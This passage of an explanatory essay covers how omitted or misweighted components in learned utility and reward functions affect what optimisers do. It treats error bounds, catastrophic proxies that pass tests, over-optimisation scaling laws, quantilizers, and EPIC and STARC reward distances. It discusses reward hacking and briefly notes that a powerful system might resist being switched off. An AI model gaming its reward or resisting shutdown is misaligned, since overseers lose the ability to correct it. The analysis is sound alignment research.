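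Freezing attributes is easier than writing them into the objective because the designer doesn't need to know how much they are worth. But somebody still has to make sure that the system leaves them alone, and the list of attributes may be long and partly unknown. Some researchers have tried to limit changes to the overall state of the world instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

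Their other remedy is to let people look at the results at regular intervals and then change the proxy or switch the system off. This isn't enough by itself, because between checks the system could destroy a huge amount of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only way to be certain of avoiding a loss would be to switch it off immediately. They therefore also assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the others.

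With an efficient system, people should build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which are roughly the ones they currently most want more of. Small improvements in that proxy are then certain to improve true utility. The sensitivities change as the world does, so people have to update the proxy before it starts to do harm. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are more sensitive at first because the service has less of them. All four attributes become equally sensitive at 5 each, so people who stop there get the full 20. The system mustn't change the world faster than people can react or interfere with their ability to change its objective.

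The combined remedy freezes all but a few attributes at each step. The system trades the least sensitive attributes for the most sensitive ones, and people then choose again. If utility and cost are smooth, and returns diminish in the right way, the process eventually reaches the best feasible state.

Neth doubts that people could do this in practice, because they would have to measure every attribute and how much true utility depends on it at each point. People usually use a proxy because they can't measure these things. He suggests a less demanding strategy, "chill optimization", in which people choose the best proxy they can, stop as soon as things seem to be getting worse, and try to find a better one. They need to know only whether true utility is going up or down. Even that can be hard to tell if the harm is delayed or something else is making things worse at the same time. A powerful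 system might also resist being switched off.

### When an omission does little harm

An omission is likely to do little harm under any of these conditions:

- Keeping the omitted component costs nothing that the objective counts, and nothing the optimiser does to raise its score affects it. This is easier to satisfy with a weak optimiser than with a strong one.
- The component improves along with the objective, and goes on improving at scores well beyond those people have seen so far. Neth warns that such correlations can disappear once something optimises the proxy, so it isn't enough that they held in the past.
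- The objective works best with the component at an ordinary level, as a fuel-saving car works best at a moderate speed.
- The lowest level the optimiser can reach is still acceptable. If the car can't go faster than 90 km/h, for example, the trip takes 20 minutes and the passenger is probably fine.
- The best attainable outcome contains little or none of the component anyway, like the sea view that the family would have to give up too much space to get.
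- The optimiser stops early, because it's weak, because it has a limited target that it can fully meet, or because someone tells it to stop while the trade is still a good one.
- Something else protects the component, such as a law that the optimiser can't break, or people who notice the decline and can still reverse it.

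## When is a small numerical error harmless?

In the 100-unit example, slightly wrong weights on quality and variety lose only about 0.5% of the attainable value. The loss is small partly because of the square roots in that example. But whatever form true utility takes, maximising the learned utility can't lose much if the two are close on every attainable outcome.

### A guarantee in three lines

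Suppose learned and true utility differ by at most *e* on every attainable outcome. Let B be the outcome with the highest true utility, and let C be the outcome with the highest learned utility, which the optimiser chooses. Then:

1. true(C) ≥ learned(C) − e, because the two functions differ by at most e at C.
2. learned(C) ≥ learned(B), because C has the highest learned utility.
3. learned(B) ≥ true(B) − e, because the two functions differ by at most e at B.

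Together these give true(C) ≥ true(B) − 2e, so the value lost is at most 2e.

Suppose a website scores flats out of 100 for a family, and each score is within 5 points of what the flat is worth to them. The best flat is worth 80 but scores 75, while a flat worth 71 scores 76 and comes top. If the family picks the top-scoring flat, they lose 9 points. They could never lose more than 10, however many flats the website searched.

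The proof doesn't depend on how powerful the optimiser is, so even a superintelligence that maximised a function with a worst-case error of e would lose at most 2e. The guarantee also covers plans with uncertain results, because if two functions never differ by more than e, their averages don't either. If the optimiser stops slightly below the maximum score, it loses at most 2e plus the shortfall.

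Only the errors at B and C matter. The learned utility can be badly wrong about a terrible outcome without doing harm, as long as it still scores that outcome too low for the optimiser to choose.

The actual loss is often far below the bound of 2e. With weights of 1.1 and 0.9, the bound is 2, but the optimiser loses only 0.07. For the function that leaves out variety, the bound is 20, which is useless because the best attainable outcome is worth only 14.14. Adding the best constant, 5, to every score lowers the bound to 10, still more than twice the actual loss of 4.14.

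### Opposite behaviour, nearly the same value

A small numerical error can completely change what an optimiser does and still reduce true utility very little. Suppose an optimiser has 100 units to divide between a and b. True utility is a + 1.01b, and learned utility is 1.01a + b. The best choice is to give everything to b, which has a true utility of 101. The optimiser does the opposite and gives everything to a, which has a true utility of 100, so it loses about 1% of the achievable utility.

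The behaviour flips because neither component has diminishing returns. If a unit of *a* always scores slightly more than a unit of *b*, the optimiser puts all 100 units into *a*. The near-tie makes this choice sensitive to small errors, but it also makes the choice unimportant, because every way of using all 100 units is worth between 100 and 101.

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, describes value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in "importantly-different directions" under extreme optimisation. Two directions can be completely different without the difference being important. Someone who saw only that the optimiser had given b nothing might conclude that its values were completely wrong, or that they omitted b altogether. Judging the harm requires comparing the true utility of the two results.

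### Errors that repeat, and errors that are small on the wrong scale

Systems trained by reinforcement learning usually receive a reward at each step and try to maximise the total. Developers often discount later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts g^t as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor g is between 0 and 1. If the learned reward is off by at most e at every step, the total is off by at most

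e + eg + eg² + … = e/(1 − g).

By the same three lines, the system loses at most 2e/(1 − g). With e = 0.01, this bound is 0.2 when g is 0.9, 2 when g is 0.99, and 20 when g is 0.999. The bound grows as the system plans further ahead, but the highest possible total grows at the same rate. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the loss is never more than 2% of that total.

But the highest total the system can actually reach may be much lower, in which case an error of 0.01 per step isn't small. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that reward functions often mix up what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. They construct a simple example where even a slight mix-up leads to severe misalignment.

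A hypothetical courier robot earns a true reward of 1 for each delivery, and each delivery takes 200 minutes. The learned reward is the same, except that it adds 0.01 for every minute on the charger, because a charged robot can make more deliveries. Under the learned reward, delivering earns 0.005 per minute and charging earns 0.01, so the robot never leaves the charger. The guarantee limits the loss of true reward to 0.02 per minute. The robot loses only 0.005 per minute, but that is all the true reward it could have earned.

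The same problem can arise without repetition. Suppose people value a flourishing future at 100, human extinction at 0, and the worst attainable future, which is full of suffering, at −1,000,000. An error of 0.001 on Cross and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1 is about 1,000 points on the original scale. A learned utility with errors of that size everywhere could rank extinction above flourishing.

An error counts as small only if it is small compared with the differences people care about between outcomes the optimiser might choose. Very bad outcomes widen the range of utilities, so an error that is small relative to the whole range can look harmless when it isn't.

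### Approximation or generalisation?

People often discuss these failures as cases of Goodhart's law, roughly the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with Eli Tyre, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that Goodhart problems are about "generalization, not approximation." The argument reappears with the 2e proof in a comment beneath Carlsmith's essay.

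Errors in a learned utility function are harmless, the argument goes, if they are small everywhere, because maximising the function then gives a roughly optimal result. A proxy that fails badly must therefore have been far off somewhere. Typically, it was accurate in familiar conditions, and the optimiser then moved to conditions where it wasn't.

Tyre objected that many ordinary failures don't look like this. When he was 20, he decided to maximise the number of pages he read per day, and soon found himself reading lighter books. Page count had never captured what he cared about very well, so maximising it went wrong even under ordinary conditions.

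Both of them can be right. Pages per day was never close to what Tyre wanted on every book he could have picked up, so the guarantee didn't apply. But the books on which it was badly wrong were in any bookshop, so the danger sometimes lies in ordinary situations, not just the exotic ones that the word "generalisation" suggests.

A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that a proxy doesn't always have to be accurate everywhere. Suppose each outcome's score is its true utility plus an error, and the two are independent and follow the same bell curve. Among outcomes that score 10, true utility and error each average 5. Selecting for higher scores increases the average error without limit, but it increases average true utility by the same amount. But if extreme errors are far more common than extreme true utilities, the highest scores come almost entirely from errors, and selecting for them adds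 almost no true utility.

Another commenter doubted that this applies to real proxies, because a real proxy's errors are unlikely to be independent of true utility. In the airport example, the faster the car goes, the more a score based on travel time overrates the trip. So a proxy with large errors can still work if those errors are independent of true utility, but only someone who knew where the errors came from could rely on that independence.

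The exchange under Carlsmith's essay raises a different difficulty. Asked what the point about generalisation changed, its author replied that in conditions far from anything people have experienced, two agents may disagree about what it would mean to satisfy one agent's values. In the hardest cases there may be no uniquely correct answer. The guarantee assumes that every attainable outcome has a true utility. If some outcomes don't, nobody can say how wrong the learned utility function is about them.

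### A function can pass a test and still be catastrophic

Developers can check a learned utility function on only a sample of the outcomes a powerful system could bring about. A low average error on that sample doesn't provide a guarantee like the one above, because a single bad mistake, like the one about the houseboat, barely affects the average.

Suppose a learned utility function is exactly right about 999 of 1,000 outcomes. The remaining outcome is the worst, with a true utility of 0, but the function gives it 1.1 and gives no other outcome more than 1. The average error is only 0.0011, yet an optimiser would choose the worst outcome because it has the highest learned utility.

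Cross and colleagues work out how strict a test must be to rule this out. Their simplest framework has finitely many states, which the learned and true utility functions each score between 0 and 1. A learned function passes the test if it disagrees with the true one on at most a share β of the states. They call a function catastrophic if every optimiser that maximises it, from any starting point, drives expected true utility to its lowest possible value as the optimiser's power grows.

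In one example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight. They would rather not turn either one, because that would cause a delay, and they very much want to avoid turning both, because the trains would crash.

| Setting of the switches | True utility | Learned utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
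| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The learned function is wrong about one state in four, so it passes if β is at least 1/4, and the optimiser then crashes the trains.

The paper's Theorem 4.1 covers cases like this, where no state has a true utility of 1 and the states don't all have the same utility. A catastrophic function can pass the test if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. Copying the true function and raising the worst state's utility to 1 always produces such a function. If β is any smaller, a single disagreement fails the test, so only the true function passes. A junction with 20 switches has over a million settings, so to exclude catastrophic functions, the test would have to reject any function that is wrong about even one of them.

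The conclusion is milder if some states are perfect, meaning that their true utility is 1. To be catastrophic, a learned function must then be wrong about all the perfect states as well as the worst one, or the optimiser might end up in a perfect state. Theorem 4.2 says that, if true utility takes at least three different values, a catastrophic function can pass if and only if

β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / (number of states).

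With 1,000 states, 50 of them perfect, a catastrophic function has to be wrong about at least 51 states, or 5.1%. But a function that is wrong about only one state can still lead to the worst outcome. If it gave the worst state a score of 1, the same as the perfect states, some optimisers would pick the worst state. The function isn't catastrophic by the definition, because other optimisers would pick a perfect state.

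A test based on how often a function is wrong can also reject harmless functions. If a learned function scored all four settings of the railway switches 0.01 too high, it would be wrong about every one and fail the test badly. But using it would lead to the same choice as using the true function. Even if the errors of 0.01 were in different directions, the chosen setting would be at most 0.02 worse than the best one, by the three-line proof.

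### The thin spike

The second framework in Cross and colleagues' paper allows for small errors. A state of the world is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The true and learned utility functions are both continuous, and each takes the values 0 and 1 somewhere. A learned function passes if, for a state drawn at random, the chance that it is off by more than a tolerance α is less than β. The states can come from any distribution with a probability density, which means roughly that no single state has a positive chance of being drawn.

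Theorem 5.1 is that a catastrophic function can always pass, however strict α and β are and whatever the true utility is.

To prove it, Cross and colleagues first raise the lowest values of the true function slightly and lower the highest ones. These changes are smaller than α, so they are within the allowed error. They then find a state where true utility is 0 and add a narrow spike there that rises to exactly 1. They add a second spike elsewhere that drops to 0, so that the new function still covers the full range. The spikes can be made narrow enough that the chance of a test state landing in one is smaller than β. The top of the first spike is now the only state that scores 1, so a strong enough optimiser ends up there.

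In a world described by a single number, with test states drawn evenly, two spikes that each cover 0.0004 of the line would pass a test with β = 0.001. A trained network probably wouldn't learn such spikes, because they would be very steep. But spikes don't need to be steep to pass the test when there are more dimensions. In a world described by ten numbers, a ball with a radius of 0.3 stretches over more than half the range of each number but takes up only about 0.0015% of the space, so random testing would almost never find a gentle slope of that size.

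Weak optimisers would also be unlikely to find the spike. Suppose the process multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(k × score), and the spike starts with a probability of one in a million and scores 1, while everything else scores 0.9. The chance of reaching the spike is about 2% at k = 100, 50% at around k = 138, and 99.8% at k = 200. A developer who tested the system at k = 50 would probably not detect the error.

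Deliberately checking the worst states would improve the test. If there were only one worst state and every test included it, no function that passed could have its peak exactly there. But Cross and colleagues note that the peak could still be as close to it as you like, so the result could be almost as bad.

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic functions exist, but they don't show that training is likely to find one. They acknowledge this, describing the function in the proof as "not particularly natural" and saying they expect most natural functions that pass a strong test to be well aligned with people. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, they would need to know how likely each function is to be learned. Machine-learning systems tend to learn simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Cross and colleagues point out that the choice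 of language can make any particular function as probable or improbable as you like.

The spike therefore shows that a function can pass the test and still be unsafe, but the spike alone gives little reason to expect a disaster from a function that passes.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

A low average error limits the worst-case error if every outcome has some chance of appearing in the test. If an outcome has a probability of at least p in the test and the average error is d, the error on that outcome is at most d/p. With 1,000 equally likely outcomes and an average error of 0.00001, no single error is above 0.01, so the optimiser loses at most 0.02. With a billion equally likely outcomes, the average error would have to be a million times smaller to guarantee the same limit.

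Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if a reward model's expected error on its data distribution is low enough, little value is lost even in the worst case. But how low the error must be depends on the distribution. For any fixed error above zero, they show that a reward model can be that accurate on some realistic data distributions and still lead to a large loss. They call this an error-regret mismatch. It arises mainly because training on the reward model changes what the system does, so the system ends up in situations that were rare in the data.

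So two reward models with the same test error can differ greatly in how safe they are to optimise. To tell which is safer, you also need to know whether the data covered the behaviour that the system will turn to. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a similar result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023). A system trained on an ordinary fit to people's comparisons can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic fit, which marks down options with little data, succeeds if the data covers good behaviour well enough.

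The other approach is to limit the optimiser. Cross and colleagues suggest Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of actions instead of taking the best one. This makes each action at most 100 times as likely as it would be if all actions were equally likely. If the average error over all actions is 0.0001, the average error over the top 1% is therefore at most 0.01. By the same argument as before, the quantilizer loses at most 0.02 compared with the best it could have done under the same limit. The limit protects against errors, but it may also rule out the most valuable actions.

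Developers who train language models often use a softer version. They subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. Fluri and colleagues find that reward models with low error can still lead to large losses under such penalties. A penalty doesn't put a firm limit on how much more likely any action can become, so a large enough error in the reward can outweigh it.

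### Measurements of over-optimisation

Reward models fail in practice when developers optimise them too hard. The proxy score keeps rising while the true quality levels off and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this as a general feature of reinforcement learning with an imperfect reward, where performance worsens beyond some critical amount of optimisation.

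A fall in true utility after the peak can be too small to do serious harm. In the 100-unit example, an optimiser that started at 50/50 and moved to 60/40 would lower true utility from the first step, but only by 0.5% in total. If the worst-case error is e, true utility can't end up more than 2e below the best attainable, whatever happens along the way.

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models against a reward model, using penalties of different strengths to vary the amount of optimisation, and asked people to compare the summaries with reference ones. People liked the summaries better after a little optimisation and much less after a lot, although the reward model's predicted scores kept rising. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries were strings of slang and question marks.

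Asking people about every summary is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled the training data for smaller proxy models, and its score for the final output counted as that output's true quality. In best-of-N, one of the methods they used, a language model writes N answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

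They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence K, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-N, K is usually taken to be log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.6 for N = 100 and about 8 for N = 8,192. With d = √K, the gain in gold score closely followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain grows in proportion to √K at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and would be gone by d = α/β. Beyond that, the formula predicts answers worse than the original model's. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, but didn't find an equally clean rule for how it affected α and β.

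Aouad and colleagues looked for that rule in September 2026. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, built on Qwen3 models, had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

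Each proxy's peak gold score, the highest that best-of-N reached at any N, grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The result also held when answers were reweighted by proxy score instead of selected by best-of-N, and when added noise changed about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

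The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it fitted the data very slightly better than √log M. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

√log M grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%. Doubling √log M from its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion.

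Aouad and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the true qualities of possible answers follow a bell curve. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the data says nothing about any of the others. The system therefore can't expect to do better than the best of 2M random draws, and the expected maximum of that many draws from a bell curve grows only as √log M. Their full bound is

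gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Their advice is to increase K in line with log(pM). With less optimisation, the system misses improvements that the data could support, and with more, it risks over-optimising.

This model explains why the gain levels off better than it explains why quality then falls. In the proof, the proxy gives an average score to every answer it has no data on, so optimisation doesn't favour those answers over good ones. A trained network may give some of them very high scores, and an optimiser that searches hard enough will find those answers.

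The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that over-optimisation is very consistent across model sizes and training methods, including methods that learn directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model. It is therefore unlikely to be specific to one algorithm.

The experiments with gold models are limited because a gold model is itself a network trained on human judgements, so any mistake it shares with the proxy won't show up as an error. Aouad and colleagues also leave tests with human preferences and with full training of the language model to future work.

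They also drew every answer from the original model. Best-of-8,192 sampling can make an answer at most 8,192 times as likely as it was under that model, so a very low average error still gives some protection, as it does for a quantilizer. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that can come up with plans the original model would almost never have produced.

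## Is an omission different in kind from a numerical error?

Leaving out variety is the same as including it with a weight of zero, and a weight can shrink to zero gradually. This suggests that an omission is just a very large misweighting. In the 100-unit example, suppose the optimiser maximises √a + w√b, where w is the weight on variety and should be 1. It allocates 100w²/(1 + w²) units to variety.

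| Weight on variety | Units given to variety | True utility | Share of the best attainable | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 14.14 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 13.42 | 95% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 10.95 | 77% | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 71% | 10 |

True utility doesn't drop suddenly when the weight on variety reaches zero. A weight of 0.01 gives a true utility of 10.10, hardly better than omitting variety. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.1 lowers true utility by 3.2 points, and cutting it from 0.1 to 0 lowers it by less than one more point.

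Without diminishing returns, an omission may be no worse than a moderate misweighting. Suppose an optimizer divides 100 units between a and b, true utility is a + 2b, and the learned function is a + wb. If w is below 1, the optimizer puts all 100 units into a. It then achieves a true utility of 100 out of a possible 200, whether b is underweighted (w = 0.9) or omitted (w = 0).

The protection that a weight provides also fades gradually. Suppose true utility is a sum of components that can't go below zero, and the learned utility is the same sum with the wrong weights. The chosen outcome's score is at most the largest weight times its true utility. The best outcome's score is at least the smallest weight times its true utility. Since the chosen outcome scores at least as high as the best one, the optimiser keeps at least this share of the best attainable value:

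smallest weight / largest weight.

Weights of 1.1 and 0.9 therefore guarantee 82% of the value, whatever the options are. Weights of 1 and 0.1 guarantee 10%, and a weight of zero guarantees nothing.

### Two cases where zero is special

A weight of zero can be very different from a tiny one if the component can be provided without losing anything else of value. Suppose a kitchen can season its food with no such loss. If the learned utility gives taste a weight of 0.001, a perfect optimiser will season the food because doing so slightly raises the score. If the weight is zero, seasoned and unseasoned food score the same, so whether the food gets seasoned depends on chance or habit.

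A weak optimiser might not act on such a small difference. At k = 10, the process that multiplies probabilities by e^(k × score) makes the seasoned meal only 1% more likely than the other.

The other case is a component that can get worse without limit. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the best attainable true utility is 6.64. If the weight on beauty is 0.1 instead of 1, the optimiser reaches 5.05. With a weight of 0.001 it reaches −1.32, and with a weight of one in a million it reaches −11.29. Each of these losses is limited, because at some point further ugliness lowers the learned utility more than the added happiness raises it. With a weight of zero, ugliness never lowers the learned utility, so the optimiser keeps giving up beauty for happiness. This is how omissions cause the unlimited losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

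In this example, even a very small weight on beauty prevents most of the damage. For beauty to fall to −100, the weight would have to be about 4 × 10^−32. So an omission differs in kind from a numerical error here, although a learner that gave beauty a weight that small would have the same problem in practice.

### An omission that looks like a rounding error

Omitting a component of value can cause only a tiny average error if that component barely varied in the training data. Let true utility be a − c, where a is a factory's output and c is how far a pollutant is above its usual level. In the training data, a is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and c between −0.01 and 0.01. A learned function that omits c has a mean squared error of 0.01²/3, or about 0.00003, and accounts for 99.96% of the variation in true utility.

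A function that includes c correctly but scores output 1% too low gives a learned utility of 0.99a − c. Its mean squared error is also 0.01²/3, so by this measure omitting pollution is no worse than undervaluing output by 1%.

The two functions behave very differently if c can reach 1,000 after training. Suppose the factory has three plans:

- Shut down, with a = 0 and c = 0, for a true utility of 0.
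- Run normally, with a = 1 and c = 0, for a true utility of 1.
- Double production and release the pollutant, with a = 2 and c = 1,000, for a true utility of −998.

An optimiser that maximises 0.99a − c runs the factory normally. One that maximises a alone doubles production, because that scores 2 instead of 1. But the optimiser would also double production if the learned function were a − 0.0005c, which includes pollution. It chooses normal production only if the weight on c is above 0.001, so a weight more than a thousand times too small leads to the same choice as omitting pollution.

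The worst-case error of 1,000 does reveal the omission, but you could calculate that error only if you already knew that c mattered and how high it could go. The same problem arises in Armstrong's airport example, because passengers' survival hardly varies on ordinary drives.

### Disaster with nothing left out

A learned function can include every component and still do as much damage as an omission. In the 100-unit example, suppose the learned utility is √a + b/40. Each unit of variety adds 0.025, but each unit of quality adds at least 0.05, even the hundredth. The optimiser therefore puts all 100 units into quality, and true utility is 10, the same as if the function had left variety out.

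Cross and colleagues study this possibility in what they call the attributes framework. True utility is a continuous function of a finite list of attributes, such as happiness or the number of cats, and it rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The learned utility is a tradeoff proxy, so it depends on the same attributes and has the same properties. Only some combinations of attribute values are physically possible, and in those combinations no attribute can be arbitrarily high or low.

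A possible combination is on the Pareto frontier if no other possible combination has more of one attribute without having less of another. In the 100-unit example, the frontier contains every split that uses all 100 units. A split that leaves ten units unused is off the frontier, because the optimiser could use them to increase quality without reducing variety.

Theorem 6.1 gives the condition for a bad outcome. Choose any level of true utility, η, below the best attainable:

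- There is a tradeoff proxy that brings expected true utility down to η or lower, for every optimiser as its power grows, if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier has a true utility of η or less.

One direction of the proof is straightforward. At any point off the frontier, the optimiser could increase one attribute without reducing any other, which would raise the proxy's score. A tradeoff proxy's highest-scoring point is therefore always on the frontier, so that point can be bad only if the frontier contains a bad point.

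For the other direction, Cross and colleagues pick any point on the frontier and build a tradeoff proxy that scores highest there. Roughly, the proxy scores each combination by the attribute that falls furthest short of the chosen point. Every other possible combination falls short of that point on at least one attribute, so the chosen point scores highest. A small adjustment ensures the score still rises with every attribute.

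In their restaurant example, the frontier is a curve that runs from high customer satisfaction to a large number of meals. By the theorem, some tradeoff proxy gives its highest score to the end of the curve where the agent gives up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. More satisfaction would still raise the score under that proxy, but not by enough to make up for serving fewer meals.

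Including every component in the proxy guarantees that the outcome is on the Pareto frontier, so the optimiser never passes up a chance to improve one component without worsening another. A restaurant agent with such a proxy wouldn't serve burnt food if it could serve the same number of good meals with the same ingredients. An agent that valued only the number of meals served might, if burnt meals counted towards the total.

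This guarantee usually rules out the worst outcomes too. In the 100-unit example, the worst outcome is to waste everything, which is worth 0, but no tradeoff proxy leads to less than 10. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible outcome only if that outcome is on the frontier. Cross and colleagues show that this requires an unusual set of possibilities, which they call "possible, but not terribly natural." They think it is equally unnatural for the possibilities to rule out every bad tradeoff proxy, as would happen, for example, if one combination had the most of everything.

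Like the thin spike, the theorem shows only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The 2e limit still keeps the loss small for a tradeoff proxy whose worst-case error is small. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on a checklist of components, but it doesn't count against a function that also gets the rates roughly right.

A learned function can also err by including something extra, as when it confuses means with ends, an error Marklund and colleagues study. The courier robot's learned reward omitted nothing, but it gave charging a small positive weight that should have been zero.

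### Close by which measure?

If omission is one end of a scale, judging errors only by their size requires a definition of the distance between the learned function and the true one. Wentworth points out that two sets of values that are close together in human concepts may be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world. He allows that small changes in human concepts may usually do little harm, but nobody knows how to formalise closeness in those terms, and he thinks value is fragile under many mathematically simple measures of distance.

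Even the choice of units can change which errors look small. Suppose someone wants a bath at a particular temperature and depth. Water that is 10 degrees too hot and water that is 10 centimetres too deep are both "10 away" from the ideal. If you measure depth in metres instead, the second bath is only 0.1 away.

Wentworth offers a toy model that measures errors by their effect on true utility instead. It starts from the best state of the world and considers small changes around it. The value lost is then approximately

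½(k₁x₁² + k₂x₂² + …),

where each x is the distance moved in one direction, and each k measures how sharply true utility falls in that direction. In mathematical terms, the k's are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, with their signs reversed.

If k is 1 for temperature and 0.01 for depth, water that is 10 degrees too hot loses 50 points, and water that is 10 centimetres too deep loses half a point. A system that can change only the depth will probably do little harm, even if its learned utility is quite wrong. If it can also change the temperature, any error in the learned ideal temperature could be serious.

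In this model, omitting temperature means giving it a k of zero, so every temperature scores the same. The water might end up cold because heating it costs money. If the learned k were positive but wrong, the ideal bath would still score highest, and the optimiser would choose it if it were attainable. A wrong but positive k does harm in this model only if the optimiser has to compromise, whereas an omission can do harm even when temperature and depth don't conflict.

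Wentworth says the toy model has a very long list of problems. One is that it describes small changes near the best state, while a strong optimiser with the wrong function may end up far from that state.

Another researcher objected that a distance between functions can't measure how fragile value is, because the damage also depends on what the system does with the function. A maximiser may do far more harm than a quantilizer with the same flawed values. Wentworth replied that the scenario can be built into the constraints on which states are attainable. We can then ask which changes to a utility function leave its best attainable state nearly optimal under the original function.

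*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) suggests that the learning process matters as well. It studies policy-gradient training, which gradually makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. Giving a mediocre output too low a reward can help, because the system is then less likely to get stuck on it. But if the mediocre output is similar enough to the best one, the same error can stop the system from ever learning the best output, because moving towards the mediocre output would have made the best one more likely too.

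### What EPIC and STARC measure

Researchers have developed formal distances between reward functions, partly because ordinary numerical distance can be misleading. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that multiplying every reward by a large constant produces a numerically distant function without changing any decision. But a function with very small rewards is numerically close to its own negative, which reverses every preference.

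EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It first removes "potential shaping", which is extra reward that cancels out over time and so doesn't affect which behaviour is best. It then calculates the correlation, ρ, between the two functions over a chosen set of situations called the coverage distribution. The distance is

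√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 if the functions are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are exact opposites.

EPIC detects an omitted component only if that component varies in the coverage distribution. In the factory example, the EPIC distance between a and a − c over the training data is 0.01. If c were spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 instead, the distance would be 0.71, about the same as for two unrelated functions. If c didn't vary at all, the distance would be zero.

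Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the value lost, but the limit includes a coverage factor, K. K has to be large enough that no situation is more than K times as likely under the optimised behaviour as in the coverage distribution. If the optimiser always releases the pollutant and the coverage distribution includes a release only once in a million cases, K is at least a million, and the limit is probably useless. If the coverage distribution never includes a release, no finite K works and the theorem doesn't apply.

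They recommend broad coverage and used random actions, among other methods, to get it. But random actions might never produce the extreme situations that a strong optimiser would seek out. Very broad coverage can take the comparison outside the learned rewards' training distribution, where their values may be inaccurate. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes this objection to EPIC.

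STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that take the environment into account. To calculate one, you remove everything in each reward function that can't affect how it ranks policies (rules for choosing actions). You then rescale the functions to the same size and measure how far apart they are.

A STARC distance is zero if and only if the two functions rank all policies in the same order. An omission therefore makes the distance positive exactly when the missing component would change how some pair of policies compares. If nothing the system can do affects that component, the omission adds nothing to the distance, which seems right because the omission can't do any harm in that environment.

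Skalse and colleagues also prove that the STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, measured as a share of the range of attainable true reward. When the distance is small, switching to any policy the learned function ranks at least as high can't lose much, but when it is large, some such switch would lose a lot. EPIC gives no lower bound, and its upper bound depends on the size of the rewards, which can be large even if the best and worst policies earn almost the same total reward.

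The table compares three learned functions for the factory. The STARC figures use a version of the distance, calculated on the three plans, in which opposite functions are 2 apart.

| Learned utility | Mean squared error in training | EPIC distance in training | STARC distance over the three plans | True utility of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99a − c | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 1 |
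| a − 0.0005c | 0.00003 | 0.01 | 1.87 | −998 |
| a | 0.00003 | 0.01 | 1.93 | −998 |

Mean squared error doesn't distinguish these functions. EPIC ranks them better, but a distance of 0.01 looks too small to cause concern. The STARC distance is large for both the omission and the near-omission, because it includes the plan that releases the pollutant. It changes very little when the weight drops from 0.0005 to zero, which fits the view that omission is the end of a continuous scale.

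Skalse and colleagues tested their measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, each with 32 states and four actions. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with value lost, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The reward functions were random, so these results don't show how well either measure detects a missing component.

STARC distances are harder to measure in larger environments, where researchers have to estimate them from samples. In a test with a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a version that differed only by potential shaping. The distance should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.9, compared with 1.7 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The estimates still ranked the four reward functions tested in the expected order, but errors this large could easily hide a small omission.

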